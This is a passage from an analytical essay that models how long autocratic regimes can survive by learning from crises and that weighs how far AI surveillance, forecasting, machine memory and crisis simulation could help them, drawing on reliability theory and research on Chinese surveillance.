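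s = (10/11) × (1 − q + qs)

With perfect repairs, s is 10/11, and a regime with 20 weaknesses has the 15% chance of permanence shown in the table. If half of all repairs create a new weakness, s drops to 5/6 and the chance to 2.6%. If every repair creates one, s is zero, because the regime always has as many weaknesses as it started with. For this reason, some software models assume an unlimited number of faults. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) defends the assumption on the grounds that a correction can introduce new faults or only partly remove an old one.

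The theory also assumes stable conditions, so that each fault keeps the same chance of causing a failure. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* calculates the effect of a change in conditions, using the example of a small program with two equally long branches. During testing, 99% of runs take one branch and 1% take the other. If real users then take each branch half the time, the upper limit on the failure rate rises about 17-fold, because the rarely tested branch still contains most of its faults. If the tests had used both branches equally, the change would have made no difference.

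A regime can't choose which of its parts events will test. Assad's army, for instance, had almost no practice in fighting without its allies until it had to. Bishop expects the limit to return eventually to its old path if the new conditions last and engineers keep correcting faults. For the same to happen with a regime, it would first have to survive the change, and the new conditions would then have to last long enough.

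The remaining assumption is that engineers find and correct a fault the first time it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for poor diagnosis by supposing that a fault has to cause d failures before anyone removes it. The limit then becomes

crisis rate at time t ≤ Nd/(et)

and a regime faces up to Nd crises instead of N. With 20 weaknesses and a fatality ratio of 1 in 11, the chance of permanence falls from 15% to 2.2% if d is 2, and to 0.3% if d is 3. Since rulers often have several plausible explanations for a crisis and strong reasons to prefer a convenient one, a d of 1 looks optimistic. The quota dispute that Bangladesh's government survived in 2018 brought it down when it came back in 2024.

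### New weaknesses

New technologies, new generations and new rivals can create weaknesses that did not exist when the regime began. Suppose a new weakness arises every ten years on average, each eventually causes one crisis, and a regime that survives the crisis repairs the weakness perfectly. Hidden weaknesses accumulate at first. If each takes fifty years on average to cause its crisis, their number levels off at about five, because five weaknesses cause about one crisis every ten years, which is as often as new ones arise.

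The long-run hazard is the arrival rate multiplied by the fatality ratio:

0.1 × 1/11 ≈ 0.9% a year

This gives the regime about a 40% chance of surviving each century and 1 chance in 9,000 of surviving a thousand years. If new weaknesses arrive only once a century, it has a 40% chance of surviving a thousand years and 1 chance in 9,000 of surviving ten thousand. Perfect repairs cannot improve these figures, because the regime finds each weakness only by going through the crisis it causes. Natural disasters and other outside shocks would add another constant hazard. *Software Reliability and Safety* (Tian, 2023), a set of lecture notes, includes a model that combines both patterns by adding a constant to a failure rate that falls by a fixed factor after each failure.

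A fixed list of weaknesses can have the same effect as a steady supply of new ones if it is long enough. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of infinitely many faults, each infinitely small. Removing some of them leaves as many as before, so the failure rate doesn't fall. A less extreme case is an endless list on which each weakness causes crises half as often as the one before. With an initial total crisis rate of 22% and a fatality ratio of 1 in 11, a regime would have about a 46% chance of surviving a thousand years and no chance of lasting forever. These odds are almost the same as those of the regime that halves its crisis rate after each near-miss. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* assumes this kind of list for software, and notes that experience partly supports the assumption, since programs tend to have a few faults that often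 cause failures and many that rarely do.

Accident records suggest that learning does slow down, and may stop. Duffey and Saull (2003), in *Errors in technological systems*, compared rates of shipping losses, industrial injuries, plane crashes, medical errors and other accidents over periods of up to about 200 years. They concluded that error rates follow a common learning curve towards a minimum above zero. Duffey (2008), in *New Laws of Practice for Learning and Error Correction*, gives the formula, which in rearranged form is

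λ = λₘ + (λ₀ − λₘ) × e^(−3x)

Here λ₀ is the error rate at the start, λₘ is the minimum rate and x is experience as a share of the total, from 0 to 1. The avoidable part of the rate starts at λ₀ − λₘ and falls exponentially, with about 5% of it left when x reaches 1. The minimum does not fall with experience. Duffey (2009) puts it at about one error per 200,000 hours of experience in activities such as commercial flying and driving by experienced drivers, and concludes that even an expert will eventually have an accident. A regime whose annual risk of collapse fell from 2% to a minimum of 0.2% would have at most a 13.5% chance of surviving a thousand years.

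The evidence for a true minimum rate is weaker than it appears from the number of cases. Duffey's formula defines the minimum as the rate at the greatest experience in the data, so every series has one. A rate that was still falling slowly when the records ended would look much like one that had reached a true minimum. The curve may therefore show only that learning slows, which would still be a problem for a regime that needs to keep learning fast.

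Some of Duffey's cases show hardly any learning. Ships sank at a nearly constant rate of about one per thousand ship-years in data from 1800 to 1950 and from 1972 to 1997, even though shipbuilding changed enormously. Duffey attributes this to continued reliance on human crews. Medical errors did not decline much either, which Duffey attributes to traditional habits, fear of legal liability and confidentiality rules. Autocracies have severe versions of the last two problems, since an official who reports a failure may be blamed for it and the state keeps most details secret.

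Nuclear power is a better-documented case. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collects 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014. Accidents that cost more than 20 million dollars became much rarer per reactor from the 1970s, and rarer again after Chernobyl in 1986. Since then the rate has shown no statistically significant decline, staying at about two or three a year per thousand reactors. The industry kept learning from particular disasters throughout. After Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, plants introduced full simulators of their control rooms. Such changes may each have worked and still not have been enough to lower the overall rate further.

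### Rarer crises or less deadly ones

Whether learning could ever make a regime permanent depends on whether there are finitely many ways for it to fall, and on whether learning makes each crisis less likely to topple it or only makes crises rarer.

A regime can make crises rarer without preventing the most dangerous ones. Suppose the regime with a 22% crisis rate faces two kinds of crisis. Protest crises occur at a rate of 20% a year, and 1 in 20 is fatal. Crises caused by splits within the elite occur at a rate of 2% a year, and half are fatal. Each kind contributes 1 percentage point to the hazard. If the regime learns to prevent nine-tenths of the protest crises but none of the elite splits, its crisis rate falls by more than four-fifths, to 4% a year, and life under it seems much calmer. But its hazard falls only from 2% to 1.1%, and its fatality ratio rises from 9% to 27.5%. This outcome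 is quite plausible because rulers tend to learn best from small, frequent threats.

Something similar seems to have happened in nuclear power. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median cost of an accident fell from 283 million dollars before 1980 to 77 million afterwards, but that extreme accidents became a larger part of the risk. Since 1980, an accident ten times as costly has been only about three and a half times as rare. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 alone accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents. Better reporting of small accidents may explain some of the fall in the median, but it cannot explain Fukushima. Wheatley and colleagues mention a wider pattern in complex engineering systems, in which better control suppresses small failures but often makes extreme ones larger or more frequent.

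Coups show the opposite pattern. According to Hamilton College, De Bruin combined data on security forces in many countries with 16 case studies and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, but not less frequent. It works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it hard for plotters to coordinate. This is evidence that a precaution can lower the fatality ratio, the kind of improvement that matters most for permanence.

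However, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, in The Strategy Bridge, reports that nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, so the ratio for coups starts very high. If half of a regime's crises were fatal and its hazard started at 2%, halving the crisis rate after each near-miss would give it only a few per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, compared with 48% if 1 crisis in 11 were fatal. A regime's true chance of survival is probably better, because a successful coup in an autocracy often replaces the leader without ending the regime.

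Mass campaigns have also become less likely to topple governments. Chenoweth found that their success rate halved in about twenty years. Better repression probably doesn't explain all of that fall, but even if it did, one halving of the fatality ratio would only halve the hazard once. For a regime to have the 83% chance of never collapsing, the ratio would have to halve after every crisis, reaching about 1 in 5,600 by the tenth.

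Nobody could confirm an improvement like that from the regime's own history. A regime whose fatality ratio stays at 1 in 11 has a 39% chance of surviving ten crises in a row, compared with 83% if the ratio halves after each crisis. Surviving all ten would therefore only about double the odds that the ratio had been falling. The ratio can also rise again, as it did in Syria, where the army held together in 2012 but collapsed in 2024.

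Whether the list of weaknesses is finite depends partly on how broadly one describes them. A regime can fall in only a few broad ways, such as a coup, an uprising, a lost civil war or a foreign invasion, but it cannot prevent any of these with a single repair. Madagascar's president fell to a mutiny by the unit that had helped bring him to power. Specific faults, such as a square where crowds can gather or a phone network that protesters use to organise, are easier to repair for good, but they seem endless because opponents and new technology keep creating more.

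A regime's most promising route to permanence would be a defence that works in every kind of crisis, such as security forces that always stay loyal. That would lower the fatality ratio even for weaknesses nobody had foreseen, so it would help even if the list of weaknesses were endless. But a high level of loyalty would not be enough, because if 1 crisis in 1,000 remained fatal and crises never stopped, the regime would eventually collapse.

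## AI monitoring and the supply of warnings

A regime that learns only from its own crises has few chances to learn and risks collapse each time. Monitoring might let it learn more often and with less risk. Strikes, petitions and angry online posts are far more common than crises, and if officials can see them and work out what causes them, they may be able to learn without waiting for a crisis.

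### Lessons without crises

A regime that faces a crisis every four or five years, 1 in 11 of them fatal, survives an average of ten crises that it can learn from before it falls. Suppose it also observes twenty small incidents a year and learns a twentieth as much from each as from a near-miss. Each year it then learns as much from them as from one extra near-miss, with almost no danger. This works only if the small incidents resemble the crises that could end the regime. Officials may learn nothing about mutinies from a hundred disputes over unpaid wages.

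Surveillance can also make a regime safer without its officials learning anything. Cameras can reduce the risk of an uprising by helping police arrest the organisers of a march, or by keeping people at home because they expect the police to identify them. That protection ends if the system breaks down. But officials who have learned that unpaid wages cause most of a province's strikes, and have made employers pay, keep the benefit even if the cameras fail.

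### What governments are using

China's systems are the best documented. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, draws on procurement papers, police announcements and job advertisements. One of its cases is the "City Brain" set up in 2018 in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. The system tracks 150 "vital signs", from emergency calls to breaches of waste rules, and by 2021 it was reportedly linked to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 a town in the district sought software to detect crowds in real time and set off alarms, which could be passed on to the City Brain. The procurement document did not specify which crowds would merit an alarm.

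Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its City Brain. Many police bureaus made similar announcements that year and often mentioned predicting risks. Other products track public opinion. Eefung, a company in Changsha, offers government and corporate clients round-the-clock monitoring of social networks with early warnings. It also offers a tool that it says makes writing public-opinion reports more than ten times faster.

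A crowd alarm mainly helps police arrive sooner. Officials could also learn why crowds form, but only if someone sorts a year's alarms by cause and studies them. Ryan and colleagues warn that vendors and officials both have reason to exaggerate what these systems can do, so some of the claimed capabilities may be little more than marketing. They judge that city brains are still in the early stages of using generative AI.

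OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has seen other parts of this activity because some of those involved asked its models for help. Its *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that used its models to write sales pitches and correct code for a tool to monitor foreign social media. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. The company's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user who asked for project plans for a social-media "probe" and another, probably connected to a government body, who asked for a proposal for a system to give early warning of travel by "high-risk" people with links to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

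OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes the most recent case. Users whose vocabulary matched that of China's public security system asked for assessments of the risks from protests, petitioning and crowd movements in Shanghai. They also wanted a concept for a system that would follow "key persons" online and send risk notifications.

All this is good evidence of what people in or near the security services want, but weak evidence of what those services have. OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used the tools, and thought it was dealing with individual users rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. The requests for risk assessments come closest to learning, because the users were asking what an incident means as well as where it is.

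Much of the effort goes into suppression instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The operations involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese AI models. Superiors could in principle learn from such reports what works. The user admitted that platforms had removed almost 200 of one campaign's accounts within days. But OpenAI also found that the campaign's posts had attracted almost no attention, and that no video on one channel had more than four views. It is unclear whether the superiors ever learned this.

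Democracies have similar tools. In *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), Sania, Ziosi and Barez compare six systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, following each from first idea to current use. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected these features to differ significantly between types of regime. They did not set out to measure whether the systems keep anyone in power.

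One of these features, weak compliance by users, also affects how a government learns. Human oversight achieves nothing if users ignore its rules, and a government whose staff do not check a system's output is unlikely to discover the errors in it. The Chinese system in the comparison is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and police had orders to follow the platform without question.

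### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The main causal evidence on whether such technology works comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers combined 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with records of nearly three million government contracts. Public security bodies had awarded 28,023 of those contracts to companies that make facial-recognition AI.

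Purchases rose after unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province. When unrest increased by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases increased by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that officials were responding to it.

Some other local change might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather. Thunder and rain affect whether people gather, but they should not otherwise affect how much AI the police buy. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest that the weather helped to cause also led to purchases, with an estimated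 effect of 0.35 to 0.38.

To find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest, they tested whether the same weather produced less of it in places that already had more facial recognition. In simplified form,

unrest = a × W + b × A + c × (W × A) + other factors

where W is how favourable the weather is to unrest and A is the amount of facial-recognition AI the police had already bought. If c is negative, AI weakens the effect of the weather. The estimates were about 0.92 for a and −0.23 for c, so one extra standard deviation of AI removed about a quarter of the weather's effect (0.23/0.92). AI combined with high-resolution cameras removed at least half. Cameras alone did not effectively reduce unrest.

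AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference either. This counts against the idea that well-run places simply had more technology and less unrest. But the estimate of c is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size. And although the weather is random, each place chose how much AI to buy, so unmeasured differences between places could still explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability.

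Most of the effect looks like suppression. Police reportedly use the technology to identify new faces at protests, track suspicious people and deter others from taking part. The purchases suggest that unrest changed what officials thought they needed. However, officials also bought more AI when the weather had helped to cause the unrest, perhaps because they could not tell why it had happened. This was a standard reaction to unrest rather than a diagnosis of its causes, though it may have been sensible, since unrest in one quarter makes unrest in the next more likely.

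Unrest also helped improve the technology. Two years after winning their first such contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, and were about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which AI strengthens the autocrat and the autocrat's purchases lead to better AI. But if the technology reduces unrest, it should also reduce the purchases that unrest causes. The cycle would slow as the regime became safer, unless officials kept buying for other reasons.

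The data end in 2020, two years before the blank-placard protests broke out despite the cameras. Ryan and colleagues report that police then tracked down participants and warned them at home, including some who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers at the time. Surveillance failed to prevent these protests but helped to deter further ones, and it may have prevented others that nobody heard about.

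### The dictator's information problem

Rulers need to know who opposes them, but people who fear a ruler have good reason to hide their opposition. The economist Timur Kuran explained this in a 1991 article on why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People who privately hated their governments had supported them in public because opposition was dangerous. Each would join a protest only if enough others already had.

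In an example of the kind Kuran used, one of ten citizens protests whatever the others do. The second and third will join once 20% of the group is protesting, the fourth at 30%, the fifth at 40%, and so on up to the ninth at 80%, with the tenth joining only at 100%. The lone protester makes up 10% of the group, so nobody else joins. If a small grievance lowers the second citizen's threshold to 10%, that citizen joins, which brings in the third, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting.

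The group's average level of discontent has hardly changed. A ruler who watched only public behaviour would have seen one protester in both cases until the second citizen joined in. Even the citizens might not have known how close they were to a revolt, since nobody knows everyone else's threshold.

Officials also hide bad news, because a governor who reports unrest may get blamed for it. The Chinese government has partly avoided this problem by letting others report. Beraja and colleagues note that censors have generally allowed news of local unrest, and that some scholars think the central government learns from such news what local officials don't report.

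The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that AI inherits these gaps. In the abstract of his conference paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he says that people under repression watch what they say, so the data contain less useful information for training AI. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem." Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprints the abstract of an earlier version, which describes an experiment with data on Chinese censorship. AI became less accurate at censoring as existing censorship and repression increased. Its performance fell further during crises, when people revealed what they really thought.

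Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace had made a similar argument in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs. Citizens in democracies can often see and protest against biased algorithms, but an autocracy has fewer ways to find the error. Its AI learns from distorted data, the ruler acts on the results, and those actions may distort the next round of data. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, a 2023 Crooked Timber piece by one of the three, described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and welcomed Yang's work because it tested specific hypotheses.

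Yang tested whether AI could identify material for censors to remove, not whether it could predict an uprising. A system could miss new slang and still detect growing anger in a city. The poorer performance in crises is more worrying for a regime, because that is when it most needs accurate information.

More data of the same kind would not easily solve the problem. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that better algorithms and more computing power are not enough either. But he found that data from freer countries do help. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, he and a co-author warn that such data give repressive AI valuable information. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks the help is limited. Political discussion inside China often differs from discussion on Western platforms, and posts on X may lack the coded language used on Weibo, a Chinese social network. In academic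 simulations, foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data.

AI has improved greatly since Yang's first results. A newer model may well detect a pun or veiled insult that an older one missed. But no model can analyze complaints that people never write down, so missing information is the lasting problem, and better models can only partly solve it.

Censorship itself hides less from the state than from the public, because a censor who deletes a post has seen it and may keep a copy. Ryan and colleagues report that the Chinese technology company Baidu says its moderation system records every decision and uses reviewers' judgements to train its models. A state with access to such records could learn from posts that its citizens never saw. The state loses much more information when people stop writing such posts.

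Rules for commercial AI may add to the problem. A 2025 Chinese national standard requires companies to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "undesirable", and requires their models to decline at least 95% of the questions in forbidden categories. A related set of test questions classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. A model trained to avoid discussing protest seems a poor choice for an official who wants to understand protest, although the security services could presumably use less restricted models.

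People still provide some of the judgement that AI monitoring lacks. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers and found that employers wanted "political acumen" and the ability to spot online trends. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, about 420 to 840 dollars. Reviewers also report errors and new coded phrases to the engineers, so low-paid graduates are now among the people who help train the system to identify dissent.

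### What automated monitoring can and cannot see

The best reply to these doubts is that automated monitoring does not depend on honest officials or honest citizens. A mayor who might hide a protest from the capital to protect his career will find it harder to do so if a camera has counted the crowd. Monitoring can also record what people do, such as where they travel or whom they meet, instead of what they claim to believe.

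This is a strong reply when officials are hiding visible events. It is weaker if local governments run the systems, because someone still has to choose what to measure, set the alarms and write the summary for superiors. Companies that sell early warnings also have an incentive to say they work.

Behaviour also reveals less than it seems to, because people who fear the police avoid certain streets and friends as well as certain words. Even accurate records of what people do while they are afraid may not show what they would do once they saw others protesting, and Kuran's example depends on that response.

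Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous events are rare. Suppose a country has 100,000 gatherings a year and ten of them would grow into serious unrest. A system that detects 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest gives nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If officials make it less sensitive to cut the false alarms to 100, it might detect only five of the ten.

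*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes this choice as a dilemma for rulers. Too many false alarms cause a backlash among people who meant no harm, while too few alarms leave real threats undetected. Governments may swing between tightening control and suddenly loosening it, as China has.

Officials cannot easily use experience to correct the settings, because responding to an alarm destroys the evidence of whether it was false. If police disperse all 1,009 flagged gatherings, nobody finds out which nine would have grown. The police may conclude that they prevented 1,009 uprisings, which is the same error as treating a near-miss as a success. To find out which alarms were false, they would have to leave some flagged gatherings alone and see what happened, and few officials would want to take responsibility for that decision.

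Monitoring probably works worst against plots within the elite. A coup may need only a few dozen people, and generals meet routinely for work, so their meetings look normal. They know how the government watches people, and some may run the monitoring themselves. Any one country has also had few coup attempts, so an AI has few examples to learn from, and plotters can study the same examples and act differently.

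Surveillance can still make plotting harder. Conspirators have to contact one another and trust that none of them will report the plot. Fear of being overheard may stop a plot before it starts, even if the system could never have detected it. This is deterrence rather than learning, because the ruler gets no warning and may never find out which officers were willing to join.

A shortage of information was not the main problem in some regime collapses. Assad knew without AI how badly he paid his soldiers, and the soldiers may not have known they would stop fighting until they saw others leave.

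### What more warnings do to the chance of permanence

Consider again the regime that has a crisis rate of 22% a year and a fatality ratio of 1 in 11. Monitoring now gives it ten harmless warnings for every crisis. To be generous, assume that each warning teaches it as much as a near-miss and makes both crises and warnings rarer. There are then 2.42 lessons a year at first, and only 1 event in 121 is fatal. If each event halves the rate of later ones, the chance of surviving t years is roughly

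S(t) ≈ (120/121)ⁿ, where n = log₂(1 + 2.42t)

The table also shows what happens if each lesson cuts the rate by only a tenth.

| | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses only, each halves the rate | 48% | 18% | 0 |
| With ten warnings per crisis, each event halves the rate | 91% | 84% | 0 |
| Near-misses only, each cuts the rate by a tenth | 5% | 1 in 9,000 | 0 |
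| With ten warnings per crisis, each event cuts the rate by a tenth | 64% | 37% | 0 |

Warnings help a regime about as much as sharing lessons with nine other regimes does. But warnings become rarer as crises do, so they do not make permanent survival possible.

The result changes if the regime keeps receiving warnings no matter how safe it becomes. Suppose it receives 2.2 warnings a year forever and each cuts the crisis rate by 1%. A collapse hazard that starts at 2% a year then falls by about 2.2% of its current level each year. The cumulative hazard approaches 0.9, which gives the regime about a 40% chance of never collapsing.

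Surveillance that deters people works against this, because it also removes the small protests that officials could learn from. If the supply of warnings shrinks by 2.2% a year, the hazard levels off at about 0.7% a year. The regime then has slightly less than an even chance of surviving each later century, and it will eventually collapse. Citizens may still complain about roads and schools, but those complaints help only if the regime learns something from them about how it could fall. Simulated crises would not depend on unrest, but their lessons would be only as good as the simulation.

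A regime could also become permanent by learning from warnings how to survive crises rather than avoid them. Suppose crises never become rarer, but the regime gets ten warnings between one crisis and the next, and each warning cuts the fatality ratio by 1%. The ratio then falls by almost a tenth between crises, and the regime has about a 38% chance of surviving them all.

Cameras and social-media monitoring mostly detect street protests and online complaints, from which officials can learn more about preventing unrest than about surviving a crisis. To improve the regime's odds in a crisis, a ruler would need to know whether soldiers and senior officials will stay loyal when the regime looks likely to fall. Those who are unsure have good reason to hide it, and many will not know what they would do until the crisis comes.

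## AI analysis, memory and simulation

Better monitoring may help officials notice trouble sooner, but they still have to work out what caused it, remember the answer and act on it. AI could help with each of these steps. It could also let a regime rehearse crises instead of waiting for real ones.

### Forecasting political crises

AI systems now forecast ordinary political and economic events about as well as the best humans. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.09, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

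ForecastBench regularly compares AI and human forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that the general public scored about 0.121 on ForecastBench questions, while "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, scored 0.096 (lower is better). By July 2026 several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AIs took first, second and fifth place in September in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants.

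The human scores on ForecastBench date from 2024, which Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects to in *Not So Fast*. For a regime, a bigger problem is that many entrants see a market price before they answer, while a ruler who wants to know which generals might defect has no such price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the entrants with enough resolved market questions scored worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it.

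AI can improve a government's existing forecasts even when it is less accurate than they are. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) put 4,974 questions to four fairly small models without showing them the existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that forecast's. But adding the models' answers to the existing forecast made it 3.35% better, and the models helped most on questions where few people had traded or made predictions.

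Unrest is harder to forecast than most of the events on ForecastBench. CAST, a model run by the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, predicts organised political violence up to six months ahead, and UN agencies use it. In The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, a crisis specialist at the UN Development Programme says such models help only once strife has begun, and that all of them seem unreliable at predicting where it will start. ACLED's chief data scientist says the best predictor of conflict is past conflict. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026) cites earlier research in which past unrest, food prices and the spread of mobile phones were the most robust predictors. A regime that has been calm for decades would therefore get little warning from its own record.

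The Economist also asked the think-tank RAND for its AI system's forecast for Iran. The system estimated a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. The regime was still in power in early December, but that is a weak test of the forecast, which implied an 80% chance of survival.

### From forecast to diagnosis

Rulers can use a forecast to judge how likely a crisis is, but to learn from it they also need to know why the crisis is likely. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* covers 5,830 country-years, 662 of which contained an instability event. Its best model reached an AUC of 0.95, which means it ranked a randomly chosen crisis year above a randomly chosen calm year 95% of the time. Its key predictors included population size and income per head. These help identify countries at risk, but a ruler can do little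 about population size and can change income only slowly.

*Candidacy and Trigger* (Sestak, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.91 for distinguishing 29 collapses from 60 stable periods. The collapses include South Korea's currency crisis of 1997, the division of Czechoslovakia and Turkey's failed coup of 2016, few of which would count as the fall of an autocracy. The stable periods come from only 12 countries. An autocrat would learn more from comparing regimes that fell with similar regimes that survived.

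Most of the signal in Sestak's model was already visible ten years before the collapse, while the timing seemed to depend on outside shocks. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project on 150 countries, found that rapid changes in political and economic conditions predict coups better than long-run levels do. Both findings may be right, since one concerns collapse and the other coups. But a ruler who believed Sestak would repair old weaknesses, and those repairs might require the kind of rapid change that the students found to predict coups.

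AI can search for explanations faster. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do a week of human research in half an hour. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. An AI with access to the archives could compare every recorded regime crisis, including those documented in languages that none of the regime's analysts read.

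AI analysis could not increase the number of past collapses available to study. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright counted about 240 between 1946 and 2017. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the army was united or the economy was growing, can combine in more than a million ways, so many explanations will fit the record equally well. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) adds that machine forecasts are poorly suited to rare events and to situations that have changed since the data were collected.

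Analysts can get more data points from one crisis by studying it day by day. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) does this with models that predict each day using only earlier days. This may show how killings and crowds affected each other that summer, but not whether another army would also have refused to hold back the crowds, because the data cover only one army.

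Diagnosis also depends on "what if" questions, such as whether a regime would be more likely to survive if it held its fire. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AIs did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts expect gradual improvement but thought that AI still trailed the best humans in late 2026. Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead. Regimes that send in the army may fall more often than others because they were already in danger, so the forecast would not show that sending in the army was a mistake.

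Better models may solve some of these problems, but *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, and that nobody has found it yet. If outside shocks set the timing of most collapses, as Sestak concludes, the limit for predicting that timing may be low.

### Machine memory

Officials who learned from a crisis retire, die or lose their posts, while software can keep running and anyone with access can copy it. Forethought's report bases its case for very long-lived institutions partly on this difference. Copying protects information against random damage. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of an error at a given point in the data, the majority will be wrong there about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, this falls to about once in 100,000. Storing the copies in different parts of the world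 also protects them against local disasters.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could store an entire AI system that had studied its founders' intentions, and question it about situations the founders never imagined. Documents alone don't allow this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem they never wrote about.

An AI that keeps learning might gradually change its goals, even if the hardware never makes an error. The proposed remedy is to keep the original AI and start up a completely reset copy whenever a difficult decision arises. The copy would need to learn only enough about the present to judge the case. To guard against a slanted briefing, the institution could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer. A Forethought paper argues that an institution using such methods could, more likely than not, practically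 eliminate internal drift.

If the Chinese Communist Party had preserved an AI adviser in 2004, that adviser could still explain why the party's own inquiry had warned against concentrating power. It would not have been exposed in the following years to the message that a party needs a strong core leader. Current technology can preserve a model exactly, so AI offers a way to prevent some kinds of forgetting.

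But the Forethought argument is mainly about preserving goals, and lessons, unlike goals, can become false when the world changes. Suppose a regime learns one lesson every ten years and never forgets any, but each lesson has an even chance of going out of date within twenty years. After three centuries its archive would contain thirty lessons, of which only about three or four would still apply, and the regime would need something other than the archive to identify them.

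Resetting copies of an AI system does not correct a lesson that was wrong from the start. Voting among copies removes errors that arise separately, but copies that share the same mistaken analysis will all give the same wrong answer. The ruler also controls the archive, and can remove an inconvenient warning from the official history, delete the software that stores it, or train that software's successor on the revised history.

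### Rehearsing crises

A regime generally has a chance of lasting forever only if it keeps learning after real crises and foreign collapses have become rare. Simulations could provide new lessons at little risk, and even a regime that ruled the whole world could run them.

Past crises are the easiest to rehearse. Hindustan Times describes how forecasting startups wipe an AI's memory, give it only the data available before an event and test how different instructions would have changed its forecast. They can repeat the test as often as they like, but the underlying model's training data may include the outcome. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend it does not know the outcome is not a reliable fix. An AI that appears to predict why the East European regimes fell in 1989 may be repeating what historians wrote afterwards.

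A regime would need simulated people to rehearse a crisis that has not happened. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes mixed results from giving language models the profiles of survey respondents and asking them the same questions. It cites an early study that reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys, and later work which found that simulated answers change with the order and labelling of the options and can misrepresent how much people differ. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that richer profiles did not make the answers accurate for individuals. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also stresses how hard it is to generate populations that behave in varied ways.

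A simulation could get average opinion almost exactly right and still miss a revolution if its simulated citizens are too alike. In the Kuran-style example, the ten citizens have different thresholds for joining a protest, and the average is 47% of the group already taking part. If a simulation gave everyone that average threshold, nobody would ever protest, even when one small grievance would be enough to start a revolt in the real group.

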